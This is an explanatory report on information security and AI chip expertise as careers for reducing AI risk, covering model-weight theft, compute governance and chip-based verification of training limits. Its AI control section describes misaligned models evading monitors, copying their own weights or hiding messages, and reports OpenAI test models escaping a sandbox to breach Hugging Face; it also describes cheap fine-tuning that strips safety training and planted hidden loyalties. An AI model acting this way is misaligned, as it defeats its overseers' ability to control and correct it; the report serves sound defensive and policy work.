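# Information security and AI chip expertise as careers for reducing AI risk

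## What the two careers are and how they came to be recommended

Information security is the work of protecting computer systems and data from unauthorised access, change or disruption. AI chip expertise is knowledge of the specialised processors that run AI, including how they work, who makes them and who can obtain them. Most people in either profession do work unrelated to AI risk. But since 2019, some researchers, funders and career advisers who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have recommended both careers. They think that few people with these skills work on the problem, and that one more could make an unusually large difference.

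The most detailed recommendations come from 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit named after the length of an average career in hours. In a 2026 job advert, *IT Security and Data Privacy Specialist*, the organisation reported that over 10 million people had read its website and more than 6,000 had received its one-to-one advice. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

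### Weights, chips and compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with weights that are close to random. The developer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. The finished weights fit in a file. People who use a commercial model normally don't have access to that file. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request, record it or cut the user off. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without those limits, which makes the weights worth stealing if they belong to a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

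Running a model means multiplying its weights by numbers that represent the user's request, a huge number of times for each answer. Training takes far more of the same arithmetic. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's Tensor Processing Units, are processors specialised for doing these calculations in parallel. In 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, Erich Grunewald cites an estimate that such chips are tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient at this work than general-purpose processors. At the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, training such a model took thousands of these chips running for months, and each chip cost tens of thousands of dollars.

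Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. Grunewald treats it as one of three main inputs to AI progress, alongside data and ideas. Researchers have found that models improve predictably on many measures as developers train them with more compute and data, a pattern described by scaling laws. Compute is also easier to monitor and control than ideas, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and that come from a few suppliers. Proposals to steer AI development by tracking or restricting access to AI chips are called compute governance, and they are the main reason anyone worried about AI risk would want to know about chips.

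### What the specialists do

Much of a security engineer's job follows from the many ways to break into a modern computing system. Jeffrey Ladish, who then worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance at the research centre GovAI, described these in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022). Their example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The paper that introduced it had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some degree of access to the model. A browser plugin on one of those laptops could copy source code. The cloud servers could also have flaws, and the core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code. Attackers can also trick staff or a help desk into handing over a password.

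Jarrah Bloomfield's *Information security in high-impact areas* (2023), a career review for 80,000 Hours, describes the daily work. Defensive staff set up security systems, check how colleagues have configured their accounts and machines, look for bugs, and write policies that should hold up when somebody makes a mistake. A good part of the job is persuasion, since most security measures slow other people's work. Offensive staff, or red teams, attack their own employer's or a client's systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do, though only very large organisations and specialist firms employ them. Jobs aimed at AI risk can be rather different. In *Standards Researcher*, a 2026 advert on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, the San Francisco organisation Security Level 5 offered $140,000 to $200,000 for someone to draft security standards for AI infrastructure that could withstand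 attacks by states.

Most of the roles that 80,000 Hours lists for chip specialists working on AI risk are in research, often at think tanks in Washington such as RAND or the Center for a New American Security. These specialists seldom design chips. One might estimate how quickly the cost-effectiveness of AI chips doubles, to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. Others map the supply chain, or work out whether a monitoring scheme could show how much compute a company has used to train a model. The results go into policy briefs and conversations with officials. Some specialists build prototypes of security features for chips, and some keep their jobs in industry and answer researchers' questions on the side.

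The two careers overlap in verifying international agreements on AI. If two governments agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would want proof that the other was complying. *AI security*, 80,000 Hours' 2026 review of security careers, counts this verification as security work, though its examples are hardware: packaging that reveals tampering, and chips that can prove their identity and location to a registry.

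### How effective altruists judge a career

80,000 Hours begins with the problem a person might work on, and only then turns to the job. It asks how large the problem is, how neglected and how solvable, and adds a fourth consideration, personal fit, meaning how well the work suits the person who would do it. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives for its size. In 2017 80,000 Hours gave solvability a numerical meaning: the percentage of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. Where progress is easy, the organisation suggested, a doubling might cut the damage by 10 to 100%; where progress is slow, by only 1%. With that definition the three questions about the problem multiply together:

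good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

The last term is neglectedness, and it can outweigh the others. Suppose doubling the effort on a problem would solve 10% of it. If 20 people work on the problem, one more adds 5% to the effort and solves roughly 0.5% of the problem. If 2,000 people already work on it, one more solves roughly 0.005%. This arithmetic assumes that a small field is small because people have overlooked it. A field can also be small because there is little useful work to do in it, so 80,000 Hours tells readers to ask whether markets and governments have good reasons for not making progress already.

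Counts like this usually use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one full-time person, so two half-time workers count as one. Grunewald used FTEs to measure the workforce in compute governance and hardware forecasting, which was a few dozen FTEs at most in 2023.

How much a person adds by working on a neglected problem also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI company hires an engineer, and its second choice would have prevented 90% as many break-ins. The engineer's counterfactual impact in that job is the remaining 10% of the break-ins prevented, plus whatever good the second choice now does elsewhere. If the company would have found nobody else, the engineer's impact is all of the break-ins prevented. Much of the argument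 over both careers is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Bloomfield thought that a person who understands an organisation's cause could do far more than someone else it might hire, because standard security advice is aimed at profit and regulatory compliance. When a reader asked why an employer couldn't just explain its needs to a contractor, another commenter described a company with altruistic aims that had tried. The contractors wrote policies telling staff to comply so that the company would not lose a sale, although it wanted security for reasons unrelated to sales. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates the kind of gap Bloomfield's argument relies on.

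### From a forum post to a career review

The recommendation of security careers goes back to June 2019, when Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser posted *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, and had seen it search unsuccessfully for a security expert. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) expected thieves, including states, to target leading AI projects. They thought a member of a project's security team could do a lot of good if they were better than their replacement or understood the dangers of AI better. They suggested that people with a technical background might train on a strong security team at a company such as Google, or at an agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ, but they had not looked far into how best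 to train and were "especially wary of making strong recommendations". At least one reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

A year later both careers appeared on a list by Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, who had asked six advisers which paths more people should explore and gave a presumption in favour of any that came up twice. The case for hardware was then little more than the common-sense idea that if AI matters and chips matter to AI, people who understand chips will find some way to be useful. Koehler had found no research that set out a strategy. On security, Koehler noted that the security expert Bruce Schneier had questioned on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether AI and biological risks deserved special emphasis. 80,000 Hours left both careers off its list of priority paths because it had not investigated them enough.

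Ladish and Heim's post, in May 2022, was a sequel to Zabel and Muehlhauser's and argued that developing advanced AI safely would take an extraordinary security effort. Bloomfield's review followed within the year, with a contribution from Ladish. 80,000 Hours promoted the career in April 2023, in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023). By then its staff had spoken to people at AI companies and other key organisations, who often said that security roles were very important and hard to fill. The staff also saw little personal risk in the advice, since someone who trained in security but never found a job relevant to catastrophic risk would still have skills that employers wanted.

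Grunewald's chip review, *Expert in AI hardware*, came out in September 2023. Grunewald wrote it as a contractor for 80,000 Hours while working on compute governance at the think tank IAPS, according to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. Most writers in this literature likewise work in these fields or fund them, so they know the unfilled jobs at first hand and also have an interest in drawing recruits.

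In 2025 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to helping the transition to advanced AI go well, and in June 2026 it revised its security advice to match. Bloomfield's earlier advice covered biology laboratories, grant-making foundations and governments as well as AI companies. The new review covers only AI, but it uses "AI security" to mean more than preventing theft. One part of the work is keeping outsiders away from a model. Another, which researchers call AI control, guards against the model itself, which might get around its monitors or copy its own weights elsewhere. The third is verifying agreements.

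### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80,000 Hours now recommends AI security to people who already have security experience or can build it quickly. It reasons that a security professional can learn enough about AI through private study or on the job, while an AI specialist cannot acquire years of practice at thinking like an attacker. It therefore advises experienced people to start applying at once. It sees the greatest demand for people in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for the rare person who combines deep security experience with a real understanding of machine learning. People who take these jobs should expect to work for small employers, with colleagues who cannot check their work, and what they build may see little use.

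The 2026 review gives newcomers much shorter advice than Bloomfield did. Bloomfield laid out a full route from a computing degree or an IT help desk, through a few years at a company with good security habits, to a job at an important organisation. The review suggests that beginners master one narrow subfield quickly, or join a research fellowship or a leading research group, because the work is urgent. The body of the review was the same in October 2026 as in June.

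For chips, 80,000 Hours likewise gives priority to people who already have expertise, and tells them that governance work should be a top contender for their careers. People with a relevant degree but no professional experience might first work for some years at a firm such as Nvidia. Grunewald calls it "unclear" whether hardware is the best focus for people with neither, unless they are especially keen on it or suited to it. The most needed knowledge takes years of study or practice to acquire.

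Grunewald also acknowledges that the path is hard to plan, because nobody is sure what work the field will need or how many more experts. Some of the work could do harm, for example by making chips cheaper and so speeding up AI. People who join industry only to learn may also stay there, because it pays better than policy or research. Parts of this advice are out of date. 80,000 Hours shortened the title of its December 2025 version, *Expert in AI hardware*, by July 2026 but left the text essentially unchanged, so a reader in 2026 still found a head count from mid-2023 and doubts from the same period about whether governments would hire chip experts at all.

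In June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* offered more than 20 guides and marked six of the paths "Key bottleneck". The list included AI security and AI hardware, but neither had that mark. Technical governance, which 80,000 Hours describes as bridging technical expertise and policy, did have it, and much of what Grunewald hopes chip experts will do seems to belong to that path.

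## The case for working on information security

People who recommend security careers expect powerful AI models to be worth stealing and think that states and some criminals can steal them. A thief could remove a model's safety training and run it with nobody watching. Theft would also help careless developers catch up with careful ones, leaving less time to make AI safe. A single break-in might undo years of other safety work. AI companies also have too little reason to pay for protection against the most capable attackers.

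### Why anyone would steal a model

In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND had just finished a study of how to protect model weights, described them as the product of everything that makes AI development expensive. Nevo cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, before counting staff and infrastructure. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, so the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief who stole the weights would pay only to run the model. The thief would also need some skill in machine learning and perhaps details of the model's design, but Nevo thought these were minor obstacles.

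The weights are also compact. Nova DasSarma, then responsible for security at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that a file of a couple of gigabytes could cost millions of dollars to produce. She worried about disloyal insiders, criminals and states. She agreed with her interviewer that a company like Microsoft was unlikely to steal a model, since it could buy access to one or hire people who knew how to build one.

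A state might want an AI model for its economy, armed forces or intelligence services. Ladish and Heim pointed out in 2022 that a government has a motive to steal one if it believes AI is strategically important, even if it is wrong about the benefits.

For several years the danger of someone stealing a powerful AI model was mostly a forecast. Nevo illustrated malicious interest in AI with ChaosGPT, a program that somebody built on GPT-4 within a month of that model's release and told to destroy humanity. It didn't get far. But in April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of a model called Mythos, which it said had found security flaws in "every major operating system and web browser". As 80,000 Hours notes, people dispute how dangerous the later public version was, and Anthropic is among the doubters. Still, a spy agency that obtained a copy of a model with that ability could use it the same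 day.

### Whether thieves could succeed

Ladish described some past thefts in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk he gave after leaving Anthropic to run Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI. Chinese hackers obtained designs for America's F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others. The US government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft but was unable to. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$, whose members Ladish described as teenagers with only slight exaggeration, took source code and 71,000 employees' login details from the chipmaker Nvidia. The group got in by deceiving people and did not need zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about.

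Nevo gave the example of SolarWinds, whose software other organisations use to manage their networks. In an attack that began in 2019, hackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor in the company's software updates. About 18,000 organisations downloaded the compromised updates, and the hackers exploited the backdoor in more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They had about 14 months before anyone noticed. AI companies also depend on a lot of outside software, which Nevo considered less secure than most, partly because the industry was rushing products to market.

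Staff are another way in. Nevo imagined an AI company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

so the chance of a leak is nearly two in three. With five such employees it would be about 10%. The figures are invented, but they explain why security staff put so much effort into cutting the number of people who can read the weights at all.

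This evidence is by analogy. It shows that capable states, and sometimes much weaker groups, can break into organisations that badly want to keep them out, but not how often attacks on AI companies would succeed. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen model weights, but he named no case. Nevo gave little weight to the best-known leak, of Meta's Llama model in 2023, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway.

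Ladish also thought that the leading states could get into almost any target. But using a zero-day risks revealing it, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars, so even these states have to choose their targets. His argument therefore relies on AI companies being among their top priorities, which is reasonable if governments come to see AI as he does.

### What a thief could do with a copy

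Developers of commercial models monitor their customers and usually train the models to refuse harmful requests. Monitoring works only while the developer controls access. Anthropic released the public version of Mythos in June 2026, and a few days later the US government ordered the company to disable it. Anthropic could do so because its customers had never held the weights, but a developer has no way to disable a stolen copy.

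Copies of a model's weights keep its safety training, but that training is easy to remove. Anyone who has the weights can train the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Ladish said that his research group had done this for a few hundred dollars to Llama 2, whose weights Meta published in 2023. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) appears to describe the same work. Meta had invested heavily in making the model safe. Using one graphics processor and less than $200, Lermen and colleagues reduced the largest version's refusal rate to about 1% on two standard tests of harmful requests, without reducing its general ability as measured by two other tests.

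Llama 2 was a weak model by today's standards, and even in 2024 Ladish called it "not that capable". But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are still much easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, than from models that developers keep on their own servers. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, but people able and willing to steal a frontier model would probably have both.

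Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reached a similar view when it tested how well two open-weight models could hack. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few tasks, but the testers got past those refusals without retraining it. AISI added that people with access to a model's weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

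AISI's test is stronger evidence that these two models had weak safeguards than that strong safeguards are easy to remove. A frontier developer might embed refusals more deeply, and Lermen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how a much larger model would respond to the same treatment. But a company that keeps its weights private relies heavily on monitoring, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without that monitoring, whether or not the refusals can be removed.

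Model theft also matters to people whose main fear is an AI with harmful goals of its own. If a developer has given a model good aims, a thief can train them out, deliberately or by accident. Another developer might distrust its model and get useful work from it only under close supervision. Ladish doubted that a thief would copy those precautions, because an organisation that steals a model under competitive pressure is also likely to cut corners in using it.

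Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tried to describe different ways in which the arrival of powerful AI could go well. He says in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of podcast extracts, that in almost all of them nobody evil steals the model weights. He thought this held whether one worried about misuse, misaligned AI or something more exotic. If he is right, security is necessary on nearly any view of AI risk. Whether one more security specialist is worth more than one more alignment researcher also depends on how neglected and how solvable each problem is.

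### Whether misuse or racing is the greater harm

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser identified two dangers of AI theft. A malicious or incautious thief might become the first to deploy AI powerful enough to transform the world. Theft could also intensify a race between developers, who would then deploy such systems hastily and do too little research and testing. They believed that most people who had studied the subject for several years shared this general view but disagreed about the size of the various risks.

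Theft of model weights could worsen racing between AI developers. Suppose a careful developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend six of them testing its latest model before building a stronger one. If the rival steals the weights, the developer loses its lead and must either keep testing while the rival builds on the stolen model or drop the tests. Even the fear of theft might make the developer hurry, since there is little point in preserving a lead that a rival could suddenly take.

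Karnofsky put most weight on security's potential to delay a theft. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that even a theft costing a billion dollars would be cheap for a state, Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often fail, and that several failed attempts might give the developer enough months to build something better. He also distinguished a theft that goes unnoticed from one that risks discovery, because other countries can punish a thief they catch. On this view, security can be worth having even if it can never keep a determined state out permanently, though critics doubt how much it can achieve.

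Nevo was more worried about misuse, particularly help with biological weapons. Luisa Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights would soon lose their value as companies released better models. Nevo accepted that this mattered for competition between countries, although a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It mattered much less for misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

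The disagreement affects what security staff should work on. If the main danger is a terrorist group with a stolen model, a company achieves a lot by keeping out everyone except the best state hackers. If the main danger is a race between great powers, those hackers matter most, and even delaying them for a few months is useful. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, also deserve more protection in that case, because a rival with plenty of chips could use them to train its own models.

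DasSarma suggested that people who expect sudden jumps in AI ability have reason to guard even models that seem harmless, since nobody knows what a slightly larger version would do.

### Why companies might not do enough

AI companies want to protect their weights, which are among the most valuable things they own. Ladish thought this would be enough to make them defend against organised criminals, and perhaps less capable states, but not enough to get them to the top of RAND's five-level scale, where a company can withstand the best operations of the most capable states. He guessed that reaching that level might take about a third of an AI company's budget, but warned that the figure was rough. A company that spent so much would fall behind rivals that didn't, which Ladish called a "tragedy of the commons".

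Economists would add a second reason, which Ladish did not spell out, that the company bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion in lost business and the rest of the world $100 billion in damage, and better security would cut the chance of it by ten percentage points. The improvement would be worth up to $100 million to the company but $10.1 billion to society as a whole. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore turn down most of the security that is worth its price to society.

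Anthropic used to have a policy of not training more dangerous models until it had protections to match. In one of the 80,000 Hours extracts, Nick Joseph of Anthropic described this as tying the company's commercial success to safety. Wiblin asked whether Anthropic would have to take the risk or become irrelevant if its security was not ready and competitors carried on. Joseph accepted that the company might fail commercially, and hoped that by then the dangers would be clear enough to make the case for a pause. Wiblin concluded that no AI company could solve the problem alone, and probably not all of them together. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to hold back training in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

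Karnofsky and Ladish both wanted governments to help improve security. Karnofsky favoured minimum security requirements for anyone training a frontier model, while Ladish wanted the state more closely involved. Government hackers could test a company's defences in ways that hired testers legally can't, such as planting a spy on the staff, and government agencies know more than companies do about vetting people. But hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI, and Ladish believed most of the best defenders work for technology companies, which pay better. He proposed a partnership between government and companies, partly because he feared what a government might do with sole control of very powerful AI.

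If a company won't pay for protection against the most capable states, an engineer who joins its security team can't provide that protection alone. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that staff who cared about catastrophic risks would at least pay more attention to state attackers and build support inside the company for preventing accidents. But if Ladish is right about incentives, the case for making strong security cheaper, or for working on rules that would make every company adopt it, is as strong as the case for joining a security team.

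### When the intruder is the AI itself

By 2026, the case also included AI control, the work of containing models that act against their developers. 80,000 Hours now gives this equal standing with stopping human thieves. The idea predates the term. DasSarma was asked in 2022 whether limiting what an untrusted model could reach was a security problem, and she said that it was and that she worried about it quite a bit. She gave the example of software in which developers run model-written code. Such code should run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and she thought common industry practice was poor.

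Developers now give AI systems much more to do, including helping to build their successors. 80,000 Hours compares a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its users did not intend, to a human attacker, but says the AI would have unusual advantages. It might have access to more of a company's systems than any single employee, act faster than people can intervene, hide messages in text that looks innocent, or influence the training of the next model.

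In its June 2026 review, 80,000 Hours wrote that AIs could not yet carry out sophisticated attacks without human help. The next month, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

Some defences, such as limiting how quickly data can leave a data centre, hinder both a spy copying a model's weights and a model trying to copy itself. Others need rethinking, since a monitor built to spot suspicious employees may not detect suspicious behaviour in an AI.

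Another reason to work on information security is to prevent tampering. An attacker could plant material in the training data that gives a model a hidden loyalty, so that it works for the attacker while appearing to serve its owner. This doesn't require stealing the model's weights, so measures that only prevent theft won't stop it.

The remaining reason to work on information security is to help verify international agreements. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested in 2019 that cryptography might let an AI project prove how it was using its computing power. 80,000 Hours adds that any such checks must withstand a state trying to cheat.

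This broader case is less vulnerable to the objection that rivals can acquire a model's abilities without stealing it, for instance by distillation (training another model on its outputs). Such methods make guarding the weights less useful, but a company still has to contain the models it runs.

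## The case for becoming an expert in AI chips

Good security keeps a model with the company that trained it. Chip specialists work at an earlier stage, on the hardware needed to train a model. Chips are easier to count and control than ideas or data, which people can copy almost effortlessly. So a government that wants to restrain a reckless developer or learn what a rival is building has reason to start with chips, and it will need people who understand them to write the rules.

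CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, had made part of this argument by 2020. It considered general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms poor targets for government controls, which left hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) developed the argument much further. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities, and disagreed about which policies would be desirable. It argues that rules on the use of AI would not be enough to prevent the worst harms. A finished model might run on a few dozen chips, so regulators could not expect to find every copy, especially a stolen one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which makes it easier for regulators to detect.

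AI chips are still important enough to support the case for specializing in them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Chips and the time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown.

### Four properties of compute

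Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs a lot of equipment and electricity. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, so 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. Outsiders can often find such a building and estimate its capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding one also doesn't reveal which models are running there, or whether the computers are doing AI work.

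Compute is excludable because a developer must either possess a chip or rent time on it from an owner, who can always cut off access. Algorithms are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Governments can also withhold the tools and parts needed to make chips. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The United States and several allies control exports of these machines and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside an AI chip. American controls also restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that most chip designers use. Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain and supplied roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Exclusion is never complete, however,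 and smugglers have taken many chips into China.

Compute is quantifiable because people can count chips and measure their speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts different models into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each can do per second. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as Nvidia's H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, although Nvidia had sold only about half of the roughly 20 million chips shipped. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction because companies don't consistently publish their sales, but a regulator with the power to demand sales records could make more accurate ones.

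The supply chain is concentrated at almost every stage. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. A rule that applies to one of these firms therefore affects much of the industry. New competitors are also slow to appear. ASML's lithography machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

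Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other things that go into a model, and against the trained model itself:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

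These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest why some people recommend both chip and security careers. A government can see and count the chips used to produce a model far more easily than it can find copies of the model afterwards.

### Forecasting and mapping

Some chip specialists try to predict how quickly AI will improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That was much slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold.

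A forecaster has to know what drives such a trend to judge whether it will last. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from training for longer and 27% from better chips. Each has its own limits. Factories can only expand so fast, and a developer won't want to spend years training a model on chips that newer ones have overtaken. Chips improved partly by doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, since halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further, so a forecaster who extended the old trend would be counting on a gain that engineers can't repeat.

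The choice of measure also matters. In the year to mid-2026, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold by the usual measure, calculations per second. Its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to an Epoch AI index that also accounts for chips' memory and the communication between them. An official who tracked only the first figure would underestimate how many AI agents the world could run.

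Other specialists map the supply chain to find where controls would have the most effect. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest American chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. Packaging joins the processor and its memory into a finished chip. Epoch AI's researchers had to estimate the size of each chip, how many are defective, and how many weeks before shipment each part enters production. The result suggests that a shortage of memory or packaging would have limited AI chip production in 2025 more than a shortage of silicon. Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

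Specialists can use this knowledge to advise governments on export rules or design new ones. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers and report very large computing jobs. They also consider changes to the chips themselves, such as a physical limit on how many can work together, or a lock that blocks risky training runs unless several parties approve. 80,000 Hours suggests that chip experts might one day work for independent auditors who check compliance with such rules.

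### Catching a forbidden training run

The most detailed of the early monitoring proposals was *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Shavit asked how inspectors could tell whether a developer had broken an agreed limit on training. Looking at the data centre doesn't help much, since training a dangerous model can require the same hardware as training a harmless one. Shavit therefore proposed that chips keep records for inspectors to check later.

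At random moments, a chip's firmware, the software built into it, would copy whatever part of the model's weights was in the chip's memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the firmware would store a hash of it, a short code that in practice only that copy could produce. The random timing would prevent anyone cheating from swapping in false weights just before the chip made its record.

The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and versions of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the run and check that the resulting weights roughly matched those the developer had recorded. If the transcript also matched the copy from the chip, inspectors could learn from it how much compute the developer had used and what data had gone into the model. They would do these checks on a cluster that both sides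 trusted and that had no outside connections, so that the developer's secrets did not leak.

Governments would also need to track every chip from the factory and keep a registry of owners, or a developer could train on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips, because a single incriminating record would be enough:

chance of missing the run = (1 − share of chips holding evidence)^(number of chips inspected)

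Suppose that the limit is 10^25 calculations and that a company with 100,000 H100s trains a model up to the limit and then secretly carries on. It uses about 3,800 of its chips for another month, which takes the total to twice the limit. If each chip makes a record every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold evidence, or 3.6% of all the company's chips. Inspecting 63 chips gives

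(1 − 0.036)^63 ≈ 0.10

so the inspectors would catch the company nine times out of ten. Doing this every month would take about 770 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to catch, because they use more chips. If the limit were 13 times as high, Shavit calculated, 60 inspections a year would be enough to catch a company that doubled it.

Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could enforce the lower limit worldwide if there were ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. By late 2025 companies had shipped twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, though many were less powerful, and the amount of inspection work grows with the world's total computing power. A higher limit, closer to the size of the largest training runs, would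 require far fewer inspections. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations.

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of problems for others to solve. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of checking transcripts. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish it from AI work. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before the proposal might never have the necessary security features. The scheme also could not stop people from copying a forbidden model once it existed. Progress on the technical problems depends on people who know about chip security, cryptography and machine learning.

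### Checks between rival states

Verification is harder when the suspect is a government, because a state with unlimited access to its own chips could disable their record-keeping. But most ways of doing this damage the chip, so inspectors could look for signs of tampering, especially if the packaging made those signs obvious. A state that didn't want foreigners in its data centres could remove any storage that held secrets, then send the chips chosen for inspection to a neutral site.

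Governments would also have to trust the chips' designers. One government might suspect another of conspiring with a chipmaker to hide a way of switching off the records. Shavit suggested that chipmakers publish the designs of the relevant security components so that any country could examine them. Governments are also more likely to accept checks that add 1% to the cost of training than checks that add 20%. Shavit's precedent for these checks was the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

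### A rule that depended on one specification

Policy generalists can learn the outline of all this fairly quickly. Those who recommend the chip career think this is not enough, because the effect of a rule can depend on details only a specialist would notice. Sastry and colleagues say subtle choices in design and implementation could decide whether a compute policy does more good than harm. American export rules are an example.

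In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. One of its tests was interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. This matters for training because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across many chips that have to share results at every step. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule, it covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. eeNews Europe reported that the rule also set a raw speed threshold of 600 trillion 8-bit calculations per second. The rule applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping either speed below its threshold.

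Nvidia's A100 transferred exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which a distributor listed at 400. Euronews (2022) quoted a company spokesperson as saying that the new chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, a statement that addressed the rule's wording about programmable chips.

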